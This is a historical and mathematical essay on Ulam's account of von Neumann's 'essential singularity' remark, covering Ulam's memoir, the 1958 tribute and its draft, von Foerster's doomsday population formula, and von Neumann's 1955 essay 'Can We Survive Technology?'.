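# Ulam's "Adventures of a Mathematician" and von Neumann's "essential singularity"

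## Ulam's memoir and its portrait of von Neumann

Writers on technology often credit the mathematician John von Neumann (1903–1957) with an early remark about a "singularity" in human history, brought on by accelerating technology. The only source for the remark is *John von Neumann*, a memorial tribute by his friend and fellow mathematician Stanisław Ulam (1958) in the Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society. Ulam wrote about von Neumann at greater length in his 1976 autobiography, *Adventures of a Mathematician*. How far we can trust the remark depends partly on what kind of witness Ulam was, and the memoir gives a fair idea of that.

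### The two men

Von Neumann was a banker's son from Budapest. He took a chemistry degree in Zurich and a mathematics doctorate in Budapest at about the same time, and by his mid-twenties he was known for his work in set theory, algebra and quantum theory. He first came to Princeton in 1930 as a visiting lecturer. Three years later he joined the Institute for Advanced Study there as the youngest member of its permanent faculty. From late 1943 he was a consultant at Los Alamos, the secret laboratory in New Mexico that built the first atomic bombs. In October 1954 the president named him to the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear program. X-rays showed the first signs of a fatal illness the next summer, and he died on February 8, 1957, aged 53.

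Ulam was born in 1909 in Lwów, then in Austria-Hungary and later in Poland. He learned a good part of his mathematics in a coffee house there. *Vita*, a chronology of his life in his own words, drawn largely from the memoir and printed in the magazine Los Alamos Science in 1987, describes a seventeen-hour session there with his older colleagues Stefan Banach and Stanisław Mazur, with breaks only for meals. In 1934 he wrote to von Neumann about a problem in measure theory, the mathematics of length, area and volume. Von Neumann invited him to Princeton, and the Institute for Advanced Study found him a stipend of $300. The two met in Warsaw in 1935, and Ulam sailed for New York that December. He later held posts at Harvard and the University of Wisconsin. Around the turn of 1944 he arrived at Los Alamos, where von Neumann took him aside and explained what the place was for. The Institute's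 article *Adventures of a Mathematician* (2021) describes the pair as "intellectually inseparable" until von Neumann died.

### How the memoir came about

Ulam had once set out to write a book on von Neumann's scientific life. In the prologue to *Adventures of a Mathematician*, he recalls that planning it made him think about how von Neumann had influenced him and many others, and about how a few people working on purely abstract questions had changed the world. He wrote that he was still surprised at how "a few scribbles on a blackboard" could change the course of human affairs. Some of the scribbles he had in mind were his own, which had led to the hydrogen bomb.

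The autobiography he wrote instead, with his wife Françoise, covers his life from his Polish childhood through Princeton and Harvard to Los Alamos. One chapter is about the hydrogen bomb and another is about the deaths of von Neumann and the physicist Enrico Fermi. A second edition appeared in 1983. The 1991 edition from the University of California Press includes a historical introduction by Daniel Hirsch and William Mathews, who describe Ulam's part in the bomb more fully than he had cared to himself.

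### Computing

To build the first atomic bombs, designers had to bring fissile material together very fast, before a weak early explosion could blow it apart. One method, implosion, was to surround a ball of the material with high explosive and set the explosive off at many points at once, so that the shock squeezed the ball inward. This required working out how the material would move.

In early 1944 Ulam and von Neumann spent several hours on this problem. Von Neumann and his collaborators had made first attempts using heavily simplified equations. In the memoir text that *Vita* reprints, Ulam remembers that the problem was simple to state but very hard to calculate, even to the right order of magnitude. He argued for "simpleminded brute force", by which he meant giving up on a neat solution and doing realistic numerical work on a massive scale. The computing facilities of the time could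 not do such work accurately enough. He writes that this was one of the first reasons for pressing for electronic computers.

Ulam had told much the same story in the tribute, eighteen years before the memoir, but there he left himself out and wrote that the need for long numerical work "became obvious". He also wrote that von Neumann had believed for several years that shock waves and similar problems called for numerical methods, and that Los Alamos seemed to provide the final push. So the 1944 conversation probably gave von Neumann an urgent case for something he already believed. In 1944 and 1945 he worked out how a machine with fixed wiring could solve many different problems by following coded instructions, whereas the electronic machines of the day, such as the ENIAC, needed special wiring for each new problem. In the memoir, Ulam adds that he thought von Neumann wanted electronic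 computers partly because the workings of the brain fascinated him.

The largest calculation that Ulam describes in the tribute concerned a thermonuclear reaction, the fusing of light atomic nuclei that powers a hydrogen bomb. It took more than a billion elementary arithmetical and logical steps to determine whether the reaction, once started, would spread. An answer accurate to within ten percent might have been enough, but each step had to be as accurate as possible because there were so many that even the reliability of the final result became a problem.

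After he and Ulam had outlined a calculation of this kind in one discussion, von Neumann said it would probably need more arithmetical steps than the human race had performed in all its computations up to then. They then noticed that this could not be right, because the world's schoolchildren do appreciably more multiplications in a few years than the problem required. Ulam tells the story as a joke on both of them, and it is one of the few places that show von Neumann comparing a new technology with the whole of human history and then checking the comparison.

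### The hydrogen bomb

Ulam's work on the hydrogen bomb began on his first day at Los Alamos. Edward Teller, the Hungarian-born physicist whose group he was joining, talked to him about how a gas of electrons interacts with radiation, a problem in the theory behind a proposed weapon called the "Super". Teller went on promoting the Super after the war. A fission bomb was supposed to ignite a reaction that would spread through a mass of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, perhaps mixed with the still heavier tritium. In January 1950 President Truman ordered the work to go ahead. Ulam and a colleague, C. J. Everett, did a rough calculation by hand, which cast grave doubt on whether the fuel would ignite. Von Neumann then ran a fuller version on an electronic computer. Ulam says in *Vita* that the results broadly confirmed the hand calculation, with the simulated reaction cooling down after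 a hopeful start. Von Neumann telephoned every few days with the latest figures and would say dejectedly, "Icicles are forming."

This is very likely the billion-step calculation Ulam mentions in the tribute. He remarks there that hand calculations could throw considerable light on the answer, but doesn't say who would do or had done them. If it is the same calculation, his two accounts are hard to reconcile on one detail. In the memoir, he says the work was done on the big electronic machine at Princeton, but in the tribute he says von Neumann was already carrying out such computations before that machine was finished.

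A solution came in 1951. In an account quoted in the Institute for Advanced Study article, Françoise Ulam remembered finding her husband at home at noon, staring out of a window, and hearing him say that he had found a way to make it work. Ulam could describe the idea in the memoir only as "a repetition of certain arrangements", because the rest was secret. Teller was hesitant at first but took it up enthusiastically within hours, having found a parallel version that Ulam concedes was "perhaps more convenient and generalized". The full-scale test that followed, code-named Mike, released as much energy as about ten million tons of TNT.

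Credit for inventing the H-bomb became contentious. A New York Times review of the memoir, quoted by the University of California Press, credits Ulam with the invention. Ulam made a narrower claim in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Stanislaus Ulam's Interview (1983)*, where he told the writer Richard Rhodes that he and Teller had set out their proposals in two parts of a joint report, and that his part had strongly suggested Teller's.

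Ulam says the morality of the work did not trouble him. In the memoir he holds that nobody should start projects that may lead to horrible ends, but that once such a possibility exists, it is better to find out whether it is real. He thought it conceited to suppose that something cannot be done if you refuse to do it. He also did not see the results as different in kind from what very large fission bombs could already do. An opponent of the bomb would answer that Ulam did more than check whether a possibility was real, because by his own calculation the Super did not work, and his suggestion changed that. His argument does not really answer this objection.

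Von Neumann shared Ulam's lack of public remorse. The memoir quotes him on colleagues who agonized over the atomic bomb: "Some people profess guilt to claim credit for the sin." In the 1983 interview, Ulam did not dispute Rhodes's description of von Neumann as a supporter of building the hydrogen bomb, and placed him politically near the center, perhaps a little to the right. Von Neumann's doubts about joining the Atomic Energy Commission in 1954 concerned the treatment of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, whose loyalty the government had just questioned in a security hearing. He discussed them with Ulam on a two-hour walk in Frijoles Canyon, near the laboratory. According to Ulam, he was also flattered that the country would entrust such a post to someone born abroad.

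### Thucydides and the road to Duke

At Christmas 1937, Ulam and von Neumann drove from Princeton to a mathematical meeting at Duke University in North Carolina. As they passed Civil War battlefields, von Neumann recounted the fighting down to the smallest details. Ulam also mentions the trip in his published tribute, but gives the date only in the memoir. The first draft of the tribute, which is kept with letters between Oppenheimer and Ulam in the *Ulam Obituary* file in the Institute's archives, does not mention the trip.

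Ancient history was the subject von Neumann knew and liked best, and he read the Greek historians in the original. He was most fascinated by an episode in 416 BC, when the Athenians demanded that the small island of Melos submit to them. The historian Thucydides recounts the debate between the two sides at length, including the famous line that the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must. The Melians refused, and the Athenians took the island, killed the men and enslaved everyone else.

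Ulam admits that he never quite understood the fascination. In the text reprinted in *Von Neumann and Realpolitik* (2017), he offers two guesses. Von Neumann may have taken a slightly perverse pleasure in how badly such brutality in a civilized people reflects on human nature. Or he may have seen in it how ambition and pride keep a people on a course once they have begun it, carrying them to "awful ends", as in a Greek tragedy. Ulam then turns to the Nazis and credits von Neumann with having foreseen the catastrophe like an oracle.

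The second guess is Ulam's, introduced with a "perhaps" in a book that came out nearly forty years after the drive. Ulam had also lost most of his own family in the Holocaust by the time he wrote, so some of the foreboding in the passage may be his. If the guess is right, von Neumann was already thinking of history as something that can escape the control of the people in it, and this might be one root of the singularity remark.

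The evidence for von Neumann's attachment to the story itself is much stronger. On page 244 of the 1976 edition, quoted in *von Neumann and the Classics* (2004), Ulam describes sitting with von Neumann a few days before he died and reading to him in Greek from his own worn copy of Thucydides. He read the attack on Melos and the speech of Pericles, and von Neumann could still correct an occasional slip in pronunciation.

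Ulam's memoir portrays von Neumann as able to predict events, but it leaves out a wrong prediction that Ulam had included in his 1958 tribute. In the tribute, Ulam wrote that most of von Neumann's guesses about the approach and course of the Second World War were "amazingly correct". But after 1945 von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate, and this "proved fortunately wrong". Ulam attributed the error to too exclusively rational a view of events, possibly the result of an over-formalized use of game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice that von Neumann had founded.

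### Ulam as a witness

The memoir's portrait of von Neumann is fairly candid, as the remarks about Melos show, even though Ulam loved him. The Scientific American reviewer quoted by the University of California Press found Ulam "transparently honest". The book came out nineteen years after von Neumann's death, however, so its details may be unreliable. Reviewers also noticed some self-regard. Daniel Gorenstein, a mathematician at Rutgers University, complained in *Summing Up a Life in Numbers* that the book includes information that shows a specialist how precocious Ulam was but means little to anyone else.

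The memoir's details are less certain. In January 1946 Ulam fell ill with what his doctors thought was viral encephalitis, an inflammation of the brain. For a time he could barely form words, and a surgeon performed an emergency operation to relieve the pressure. His speech recovered completely, but he admits that much of what led up to the operation stayed hazy and that he pieced it together from what his wife told him. Gian-Carlo Rota, a younger mathematician who became a close friend in the 1960s, found his talk brilliant but noticed that he seemed to avoid details and changed the subject after a few minutes. One of Ulam's collaborators from the 1930s told Rota that he and Ulam used to sit at the blackboard for hours before the illness.

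His late interviews support this in small ways. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Stanislaus Ulam's Interview (1979)* he guessed 1957 for the Oppenheimer hearing, which took place in April 1954, and could not remember whether his own book discussed it. In 1983 Rhodes reminded him that, according to the memoir, he had first taken his hydrogen bomb idea to the physicist Carson Mark. Ulam now thought it had possibly been Norris Bradbury, the laboratory's director. He also retold von Neumann's joke about becoming a commissioner, which played on the title's similarity to a French word. Ulam gave the word's meaning as an errand boy in the memoir and a luggage porter in the 1983 interview. These differences affect a date, a name or a word, but not the point of the story. Ulam probably would not have objected to this verdict, since he told his 1979 interviewer, the historian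 Martin Sherwin, that complete historical truth is unattainable and that people see the past through distorting lenses and fog.

### Technology and the future

Some of the memoir's talk about the future concerns the weather. Ulam writes that at a secret Los Alamos conference on the Super in April 1946, von Neumann and Teller discussed how one might change the weather. Von Neumann published on the subject in 1955. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History interview, Rhodes asked whether this was an extension of the weapons work. Ulam said it was not at all, and that it came from von Neumann's interest in meteorology and in what computers could do for it. He remembered wondering just as idly with Fermi whether a small push could upset the Gulf Stream and, with it, the world's economies.

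Elsewhere Ulam calls the arrival of nuclear energy a revolution, and suggests that Oppenheimer, having helped to start it, took no pleasure in the thought of "still bigger revolutions to come". Von Neumann once told Ulam that as a very young man he had believed nuclear energy would become available within his lifetime and change the order of human activities.

The known source for the singularity remark is Ulam's tribute, which he wrote much closer to the events than the memoir. He sent the draft to Oppenheimer, then director of the Institute, on December 30, 1957, less than eleven months after von Neumann's death. In their letters, Ulam apologized that he had written it in haste to meet a deadline and had not yet corrected it, and Oppenheimer replied that he would not change a word.

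## The "essential singularity" sentence of 1958

The singularity remark takes up one sentence, in a sketch of von Neumann's personality on the fifth page of the tribute. Ulam writes that one conversation "centered on the ever accelerating progress of technology" and on changes in how people live. This "gives the appearance of approaching some essential singularity" in human history, beyond which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue." Ulam then moves on to von Neumann's sense of humor.

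### What Ulam reported

Just before the singularity sentence, Ulam recalls that von Neumann once worried that civilization might come to value abstract science less. He quotes von Neumann directly, ending with "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future." The singularity sentence itself has no quotation marks. Ulam gives no date or place for the conversation, so it could have happened at any time between 1935, when the two men met, and von Neumann's death. He doesn't name the speakers, who were presumably von Neumann and himself, or say which of them came up with the word "singularity".

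The grammar doesn't settle whether the comparison with a singularity was von Neumann's or Ulam's. A writer reporting someone else's opinion would normally use the past tense, "which gave the appearance", but Ulam wrote "gives". He may have meant only that the acceleration was still going on, or the comparison may be his own comment on their conversation about technology, added when he wrote the tribute. A single verb is weak evidence, though, and English was not his first language.

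The phrase may be von Neumann's own. In the next paragraph Ulam writes that von Neumann liked to comment on history "with a mathematician's formulation", often ironically. Some of these jokes had the humor of a statement that is true only of an empty collection, just as it is true that every unicorn in a room is asleep if the room has no unicorns. A remark about a singularity in human history would fit this habit, and he might have made it partly as a joke. On the following page, however, Ulam himself uses another term from the same branch of mathematics to describe von Neumann's forecasting. Both men evidently talked like this, and the text doesn't show whose phrase it was.

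The claim is cautious. Technology only "gives the appearance" of approaching a singularity, and "as we know them" leaves open that human affairs would go on in some other form. Ulam also doesn't mention machines in the remark. The tribute has separate sections on electronic computers and on automata, and a passage about nuclear energy near the end, but he instead put the remark next to von Neumann's worry about what people will care about in the future, which suggests a conversation about civilization in general.

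### The draft

The letters between Oppenheimer and Ulam are in the records of the director's office at the Institute for Advanced Study, along with Ulam's hurried first draft. The singularity sentence is on page 8 of the draft, word for word as in print. Ulam had asked what he should omit or add. Oppenheimer replied on January 9 that he liked the alternation of "intimate and formal" and wanted no words changed.

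Ulam did change some of the text. Close to the singularity sentence, he replaced "divination" of new truths with "intuition" and moved a remark about the mathematicians who had influenced von Neumann. A page later he added the drive to Duke. The Bulletin's editors recorded the article as received on February 8, 1958, a year to the day after von Neumann's death. The revisions show that Ulam went back over this part of the text and kept the sentence as it was, which makes a careless choice of words less likely. They don't show how well he remembered the conversation. Oppenheimer's approval adds little, because although he knew von Neumann well, he may never have heard about this conversation.

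### Growth that reaches infinity

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops being well behaved, for example because it grows without limit. Exponential growth, which people often associate with technology, has no such point. Something that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 1,024 after ten years and about 10³⁰ after a hundred, but its size is finite on every date.

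To reach infinity in a finite time, a quantity has to grow faster than in proportion to its size. Suppose that its rate of growth equals the square of its size, and that it has size 1 at time 0. Its size at time *t* is then 1/(1−*t*). It reaches 2 at *t* = 0.5, 4 at *t* = 0.75 and 8 at *t* = 0.875. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit in before *t* = 1, when the denominator is zero. Mathematicians call this kind of singularity, where a function grows to infinity in a regular way, a pole.

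In November 1960, two years after the tribute, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a formula for world population that had a pole. They fitted it to 24 estimates running from the time of Christ to 1958. Willms explains in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in the best fit, the population grew nearly in proportion to the square of its size. The three researchers had a reason to expect such growth. Crowding slows the growth of animal populations because animals compete for food, but people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger human population might develop better technology and grow faster still.

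Roughly, the formula gives the population as 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026. By the paper's calculations, Charlemagne could have predicted the final date to within 300 years from the evidence of his own day, and Napoleon to within 30. The paper's best estimate was 2026.87, published as Friday, November 13, 2026, with a margin of error of five and a half years either way. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says the exact day was a joke, because November 13 was von Foerster's birthday.

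The formula did well for a generation. Stuart Umpleby's 1987 article in Science was called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and according to Willms population was still ahead in 1994. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's accuracy began to falter around 1993. Cohen attributes this to von Foerster not allowing for people choosing to have fewer children. For mid-2024, the formula gives a population of more than 70 billion. The United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) put the real figure at 8.2 billion and projected a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026), an Austrian newspaper report, still gave that projection in July 2026, and the Friday in November for which the formula predicted an infinite population has since passed.

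Von Foerster would probably not have been surprised. When the paper came out, *Time* magazine reported that he did not really believe the population would become infinite. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, went through his papers and found his intentions hard to determine. Von Foerster had trained as a magician, and he stayed deadpan when he defended the paper in print. In an early version humanity was going to "choke" to death, which he and his co-authors changed to the funnier "be squeezed". Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's “doomsday” equation*, is surer about what he meant, having discussed the paper with him. In Rocha's account, the paper was a tongue-in-cheek warning to do something about population growth, and was also meant to show that past data are a poor guide to a system that can adapt.

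If a formula fitted to history has a pole at some future date, it will almost certainly fail before then. Someone who said that accelerating technology "gives the appearance" of approaching a singularity could have meant just this.

### Essential singularities

Ulam wrote "essential singularity", which is different from a pole, and we need complex numbers to explain the difference. A complex number is the sum of an ordinary number and a multiple of *i*, the square root of −1. We can picture it as a point on a plane, with the ordinary numbers along a horizontal line and the multiples of *i* along a vertical one. Its size is its distance from zero. We can approach a point on a plane from many directions, and the difference depends on whether a function behaves the same way along all of them.

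The function 1/*z* has a pole at 0, and its size depends only on how close *z* is to 0. The function *e*^(1/*z*), where *e* is about 2.718, has an essential singularity at 0. The table gives the sizes of both functions at three points, each 0.1 from 0.

| *z* | Size of 1/*z* | Size of *e*^(1/*z*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | about 22,026 |
| −0.1 | 10 | about 0.000045 |
| 0.1*i* | 10 | 1 |

The difference grows as *z* approaches 0. At *z* = 0.01 the size of *e*^(1/*z*) is about 2.7 × 10⁴³, while at *z* = 0.01*i* it is still exactly 1. The singularity is essential because the function has no limit at 0, finite or infinite.

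The French mathematician Émile Picard proved, in what is known as his great theorem, that inside any circle around an essential singularity, however small, the function takes every complex number as a value infinitely many times, with at most one exception. For *e*^(1/*z*) the exception is 0. The function equals 2, for instance, at points about 0.16, 0.016 and 0.0016 from zero, and at infinitely many points closer in. So if you know only that *z* is very close to 0, you know almost nothing about the function's value.

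### Taking the term literally

If the speaker meant the technical term, the comparison was more about unpredictability than infinite speed. The physics blog Backreaction (2014) describes it this way, as a "possible breakdown of predictability" in technological development, though it credits the word to von Neumann himself.

The conversation was about *acceleration*, which sounds more like a pole, but change can accelerate towards an essential singularity too. The function sin(1/*t*), for example, also has an essential singularity at 0. As time *t* runs towards 0 from below, the function swings between −1 and 1 faster and faster, with no trend to extrapolate. It completes about 14 full swings between *t* = −0.1 and *t* = −0.01, then about 143 between *t* = −0.01 and *t* = −0.001, in a tenth of the time. As a picture of history this suits the sentence rather well, but nothing in the tribute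 suggests that either man had it in mind.

The phrase "could not continue" is harder to make sense of. The function *e*^(1/*z*) has values on both sides of 0, as the table shows, so something does lie beyond the singularity. A natural boundary, which is a curve that a function cannot be extended across, would fit better. One example comes from the infinite sum *z* + *z*² + *z*⁴ + *z*⁸ + …, in which each exponent after the first is double the last. The sum has a finite value wherever *z* is less than 1 away from zero, but its singularities are packed so densely around the circle at distance 1 that they leave no gap through which to extend the function.

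A defender of the phrase could reply that this asks too much of it. A path in the plane can go around 0 to reach the other side, but history has only one dimension, so there is no path around a date.

Von Neumann's own research offers another possibility. Ulam writes elsewhere in the tribute that von Neumann studied gases in which shock waves form, starting at the beginning of the Second World War. At a shock, the equations for smooth flow break down even though the gas keeps flowing, and the physicist needs an extra rule to get past that point. This matches "human affairs, as we know them" quite closely, but a shock isn't an essential singularity in the technical sense either.

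"Essential" may also be an ordinary adjective, so that the phrase just means some fundamental break. The vague "some" in front of it favors this reading. But Ulam was writing in the Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society, and he must have known that its readers would recognize the technical term. Most likely he or von Neumann chose a phrase that sounded right to a mathematician, without working out the comparison in detail.

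### Forecasting by analytic continuation

Ulam uses the other mathematical term on the next page, where he writes that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his views of the future "by inducing a sort of analytic continuation." Analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where it was first defined, in the only way its known values allow.

The sum 1 + *z* + *z*² + *z*³ + … is a standard example. It adds up to 1/(1−*z*) whenever *z* is less than 1 away from zero, so at *z* = 0.5 the total is 2. At *z* = 2 the sum is 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + …, which grows forever and has no ordinary total, but 1/(1−*z*) equals −1 there. The formula 1/(1−*z*) is the only analytic function (roughly, one that is smooth in the complex sense) that agrees with the original sum wherever the sum has a total. So a function's values on one small patch determine its values far away, as long as some path between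 the two avoids the singularities.

This is high praise for a forecaster. Ulam is suggesting that von Neumann knew the past in such detail that the future seemed to follow from it. The draft in the file of Oppenheimer and Ulam has "analytic prolongation", which is close to the French name for the method, and Ulam replaced it with the standard English term. He evidently wanted the proper mathematical term here, which makes it a little more likely that he also meant "essential singularity", one page earlier, as a proper term.

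Ulam never connects the two passages, though joining them gives an attractive interpretation. If von Neumann forecast by continuing the past, then a singularity in history would be the point where his method fails. The singularity sentence would then be mainly about the limits of foresight, and technology would be what brings us to those limits. But the forecasts Ulam discusses are about politics and war, and he doesn't mention technology there. He also blames the failed forecast of a postwar calamity on von Neumann's way of thinking, and doesn't suggest that history had reached a point where prediction was impossible.

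The comparison has a further problem, unrelated to singularities. Two analytic functions that agree exactly over any stretch of time, however short, agree for as long as both can be continued, but a historical quantity can follow a curve for decades and then leave it. World population stayed close to von Foerster's curve for some thirty years after he published it, then fell below it as people had fewer children.

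## What von Neumann wrote about accelerating technology

Ulam's report is second-hand, but von Neumann also wrote about accelerating technology himself in *Can We Survive Technology?*, which Fortune magazine published in June 1955, while he was serving on the Atomic Energy Commission. Fortune had asked well-known Americans to picture the next 25 years for a collection, "The Fabulous Future: America in 1980". Ellenberg (2025) notes in *Americans to Celebrate* that the other contributors, who included Chief Justice Earl Warren, were mostly cheerful, but von Neumann was not. He opens with a "rapidly maturing crisis", which he blames on technology advancing in a world that had become too small and too poorly organized for it.

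### Running out of room

The industrial revolution brought cheaper energy, easier control and faster communication. Von Neumann thinks this mostly let people do larger things in the same time, rather than making things happen sooner, because people's reaction times and habits set the pace of most activities, and these hardly change. A government that replaces its couriers with a telegraph, for example, may still need a week to reach a decision, but it can run a larger territory in that week.

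From the mid-eighteenth to the early twentieth century, this expansion eased the tensions that technology created by spreading them over new territory and into larger political units. But the earth has a fixed size, and von Neumann thought that technology had reached this limit or was very close to it, so the effects of further acceleration could no longer be spread over a larger area. He saw the first signs in war. By 1940 even the larger countries of continental western Europe were too small to survive a major defeat, and only Russia was large enough to do so. Aircraft and then nuclear weapons made Russia too small as well. He wrote that existing nations would soon be as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900.

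The claim about human reaction times is the easiest to attack. Von Neumann himself makes an exception to it, saying that a minor invention in nuclear weapons might decide a war before the other side could devise a countermeasure. Machines can also take people out of a process. On May 6, 2010, computers trading with one another helped push American share prices down by several percent, and prices recovered most of the loss within an hour. Where people no longer set the pace, faster technology does shorten processes. This weakens his explanation of the past but makes the crisis he predicted worse, because the world then has less time as well as less room.

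A more serious problem is that the earth's size limits only half of the safety valve. The other half, by von Neumann's own account, was political integration, which still had a long way to go in 1955. Within two years, six western European countries had agreed to found the European Economic Community. Von Neumann would probably have accepted this objection, because he says near the end that the world will need new political forms.

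### The case against bans

Von Neumann argued that useful techniques can't be separated from dangerous ones. Anyone who learned how to improve the climate would also have learned how to wage war with it. He thought that the more useful a technique could be, the more it could also destabilize the world, so the danger lay in technological power itself and not in one particularly harmful invention. As evidence, he cited military secrecy, which had kept classified science separate from open science for only perhaps five years, despite great effort. He expected any division between useful and harmful subjects to disappear within about a decade.

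The scientist and writer Michael Nielsen agrees with much of this. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), he reads the essay as a general argument about technology, even though its examples are mostly nuclear weapons and climate control. But he also supports differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. He points out that it matters whether an effective missile shield arrives before or after many countries have intercontinental missiles. The order of inventions can therefore matter even if nobody can hold off the harmful ones forever. Von Neumann half concedes this when he says that a gain of a few years can be important for military secrets, but he insists that any separation of useful from harmful technology would have to last. They disagree about how much a delay helps, which depends on whether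 anyone can use the time to build a defense.

He then gives three reasons why banning a technology would fail:

- The parts of science and technology depend on one another so closely that, in the long run, only an end to all technological progress would be enough.
- A ban would have to be worldwide, because any country could gain a military advantage by breaking it. An authority capable of enforcing it would have to be so powerful and so well designed that its existence would mean the world had already solved its international problems.
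- Prohibition goes against the whole ethos of the industrial age. Von Neumann considered this the most important reason. He thought people would accept such a ban only after the disasters they feared had happened, and even the world wars hadn't disillusioned them enough.

Attempts since 1955 to control dangerous technologies have had mixed results. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out the gases in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, without a world government or an end to progress in chemistry. But industry could find substitutes, and the gases gave nobody a military advantage, so there was much less temptation to cheat than in the cases that worried von Neumann. Biological weapons fit his argument better. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against them and then secretly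 built up a huge program. Nuclear weapons fall in between. The 1968 treaty against their spread hasn't stopped it completely, but only nine countries have them, and many more could have built them. A 1977 convention bans using changes to the environment as a weapon, though nobody has been able to wage climatic warfare on the scale he imagined.

So bans can work without the near-perfect authority that von Neumann thought necessary, but they are least reliable where people gain by cheating. Nielsen adds that if there were a cheap and easy recipe for making a large black hole on the earth's surface, the only protection would probably be to suppress the research that led to it. He finds such a recipe implausible, but the example shows that a ban might be better than any alternative even if it were very hard to enforce.

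*Like the Web Is Part of the Spider*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, describes von Neumann as seeing technological advances as inevitable. Von Neumann's own wording is slightly weaker. He says that advice to hold back is "unlikely to be heeded" and allows that a catastrophe could change this.

### "For progress there is no cure"

Von Neumann would have preferred to abolish war rather than technology, but he wasn't confident that abolishing war would work either. The revulsion that followed the First World War had lasted less than twenty years, and he expected memories of the Second to fade too. The remaining option was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". His line "For progress there is no cure", from this part of the essay, means that no single measure will make progress permanently safe, and that people will have to keep using their judgment from day to day.

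Relying on a long sequence of decisions is demanding, however, because small yearly risks add up. If the world has a 99 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe each year, its chance of getting through a century is only about 37 percent. At 99.9 percent a year, it is about 90 percent. Small decisions are enough in the long run only if some of them also make later years safer, for example by creating the new political forms that von Neumann wanted.

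Von Neumann ends with what he calls the most hopeful answer, which is that humanity has faced similar tests before and seems to have an inborn ability to come through, "after varying amounts of trouble". This fits badly with the rest of the essay, because people passed the earlier tests while they still had room to expand, and his main argument is that the room has run out. Nielsen also thinks people have coped surprisingly well so far, but doubts this will continue if artificial intelligence far beyond the human level makes new problems arrive faster.

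### How the forecasts turned out

Of the technologies in the essay's forecasts, von Neumann put the most weight on nuclear energy. He wrote that within a few decades energy might be as free as "the unmetered air", with coal and oil used mainly as raw materials for chemicals. He also expected industry to transmute elements on a massive scale, which he called "alchemy rather than chemistry". By 1980 the world was in its second oil crisis in seven years, and nuclear reactors produced less than a tenth of its electricity. His forecast allowed some time beyond 1980, but that time has also passed, and fossil fuels still supply most of the world's energy. Transmutation never became a large-scale industry.

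He also thought that people would probably begin to intervene in the climate within a few decades. One method was to spread a microscopic layer of colored material over ice fields so that they would reflect less sunlight and melt. He estimated that such projects would cost about as much as building a railway system. The main difficulty was predicting the results, but he believed that science was quickly becoming able to do so. In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz found that even in a very simple model of the atmosphere, tiny differences at the start can grow until two forecasts no longer resemble each other. This is a serious obstacle to steering individual storms, which von Neumann hoped to do. It matters less for long-term averages, and his idea that dust high in the atmosphere could cool the planet survives in present-day geoengineering proposals.

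Von Neumann wrote that carbon dioxide from burning coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit. He probably overstated the warming up to that time, but he was right about the mechanism, and by the 2020s the world was more than two degrees Fahrenheit warmer than in the late nineteenth century. He mentioned the warming as a sign that people might learn to control the climate, not as a forecast. He had little reason to expect much more of it, since he expected nuclear power to replace coal and oil.

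Von Neumann's most accurate predictions were about automation, and they had all come true by 1980. He described machines with up to 10,000 vacuum tubes that made only a few errors per day or week. He had no doubt that industry would use such machines to control its processes, and that others would use them for logistics and economic planning. He also noticed that semiconductors seemed to be speeding up the development of these machines.

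### The essay and the singularity sentence

Ulam's sentence about an "essential singularity" and von Neumann's essay both describe technology accelerating towards some kind of limit, after which life is hard to foresee. Von Neumann writes that nobody can predict the end of the crisis or what will follow it, and that most first guesses about how a new technology will change politics turn out to be wrong. If "singularity" meant a point where forecasts fail, he published a similar view.

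Unlike the limit in Ulam's sentence, the one in the essay comes from the size of the earth and the weakness of international politics, and technology has already more or less reached it. Progress doesn't have to become infinitely fast to reach this limit, since a steady rate would have reached it too, but later. The essay is also somewhat more hopeful, because von Neumann expects humanity to muddle through, whereas in Ulam's sentence human affairs could not continue "as we know them".

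The essay is better evidence about the conversation if the two men talked in the early 1950s, when von Neumann probably had the essay's ideas in mind. If they talked before the war, he can't have been thinking of the nuclear weapons that made the crisis so urgent for him in 1955.

### Did he have thinking machines in mind?

Von Neumann discusses computers under automatic control, which he traces back to the valves of Watt's steam engine, and says that they perform "regulated, preplanned actions". He never suggests in the essay that machines might come to think for themselves. When he sums up the developments that worry him, he lists automation alongside energy, communications and climate control.

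Near the end of the tribute, Ulam similarly writes that von Neumann strongly believed the release of nuclear energy would change society, and especially science, more profoundly than any earlier technological discovery. This is good evidence that nuclear energy was central to von Neumann's view of the future. It doesn't show that he ranked it above computers, because the comparison is with earlier discoveries and the electronic computer arrived at about the same time as the bomb.

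The best evidence that computers were part of von Neumann's worries about the future is a remark he reportedly made to his wife Klára in 1945. According to *John von Neumann, not the coldest of cold warriors* (Spinney, 2021), an exhausted von Neumann told her that the energy source he was helping to develop would make scientists both hated and wanted in every country. He then said that the computer would one day be even more important, and potentially more dangerous. But the remark was private and presumably survives only through Klára, and a computer could seem dangerous to a weapons scientist in 1945 even if it could not think.

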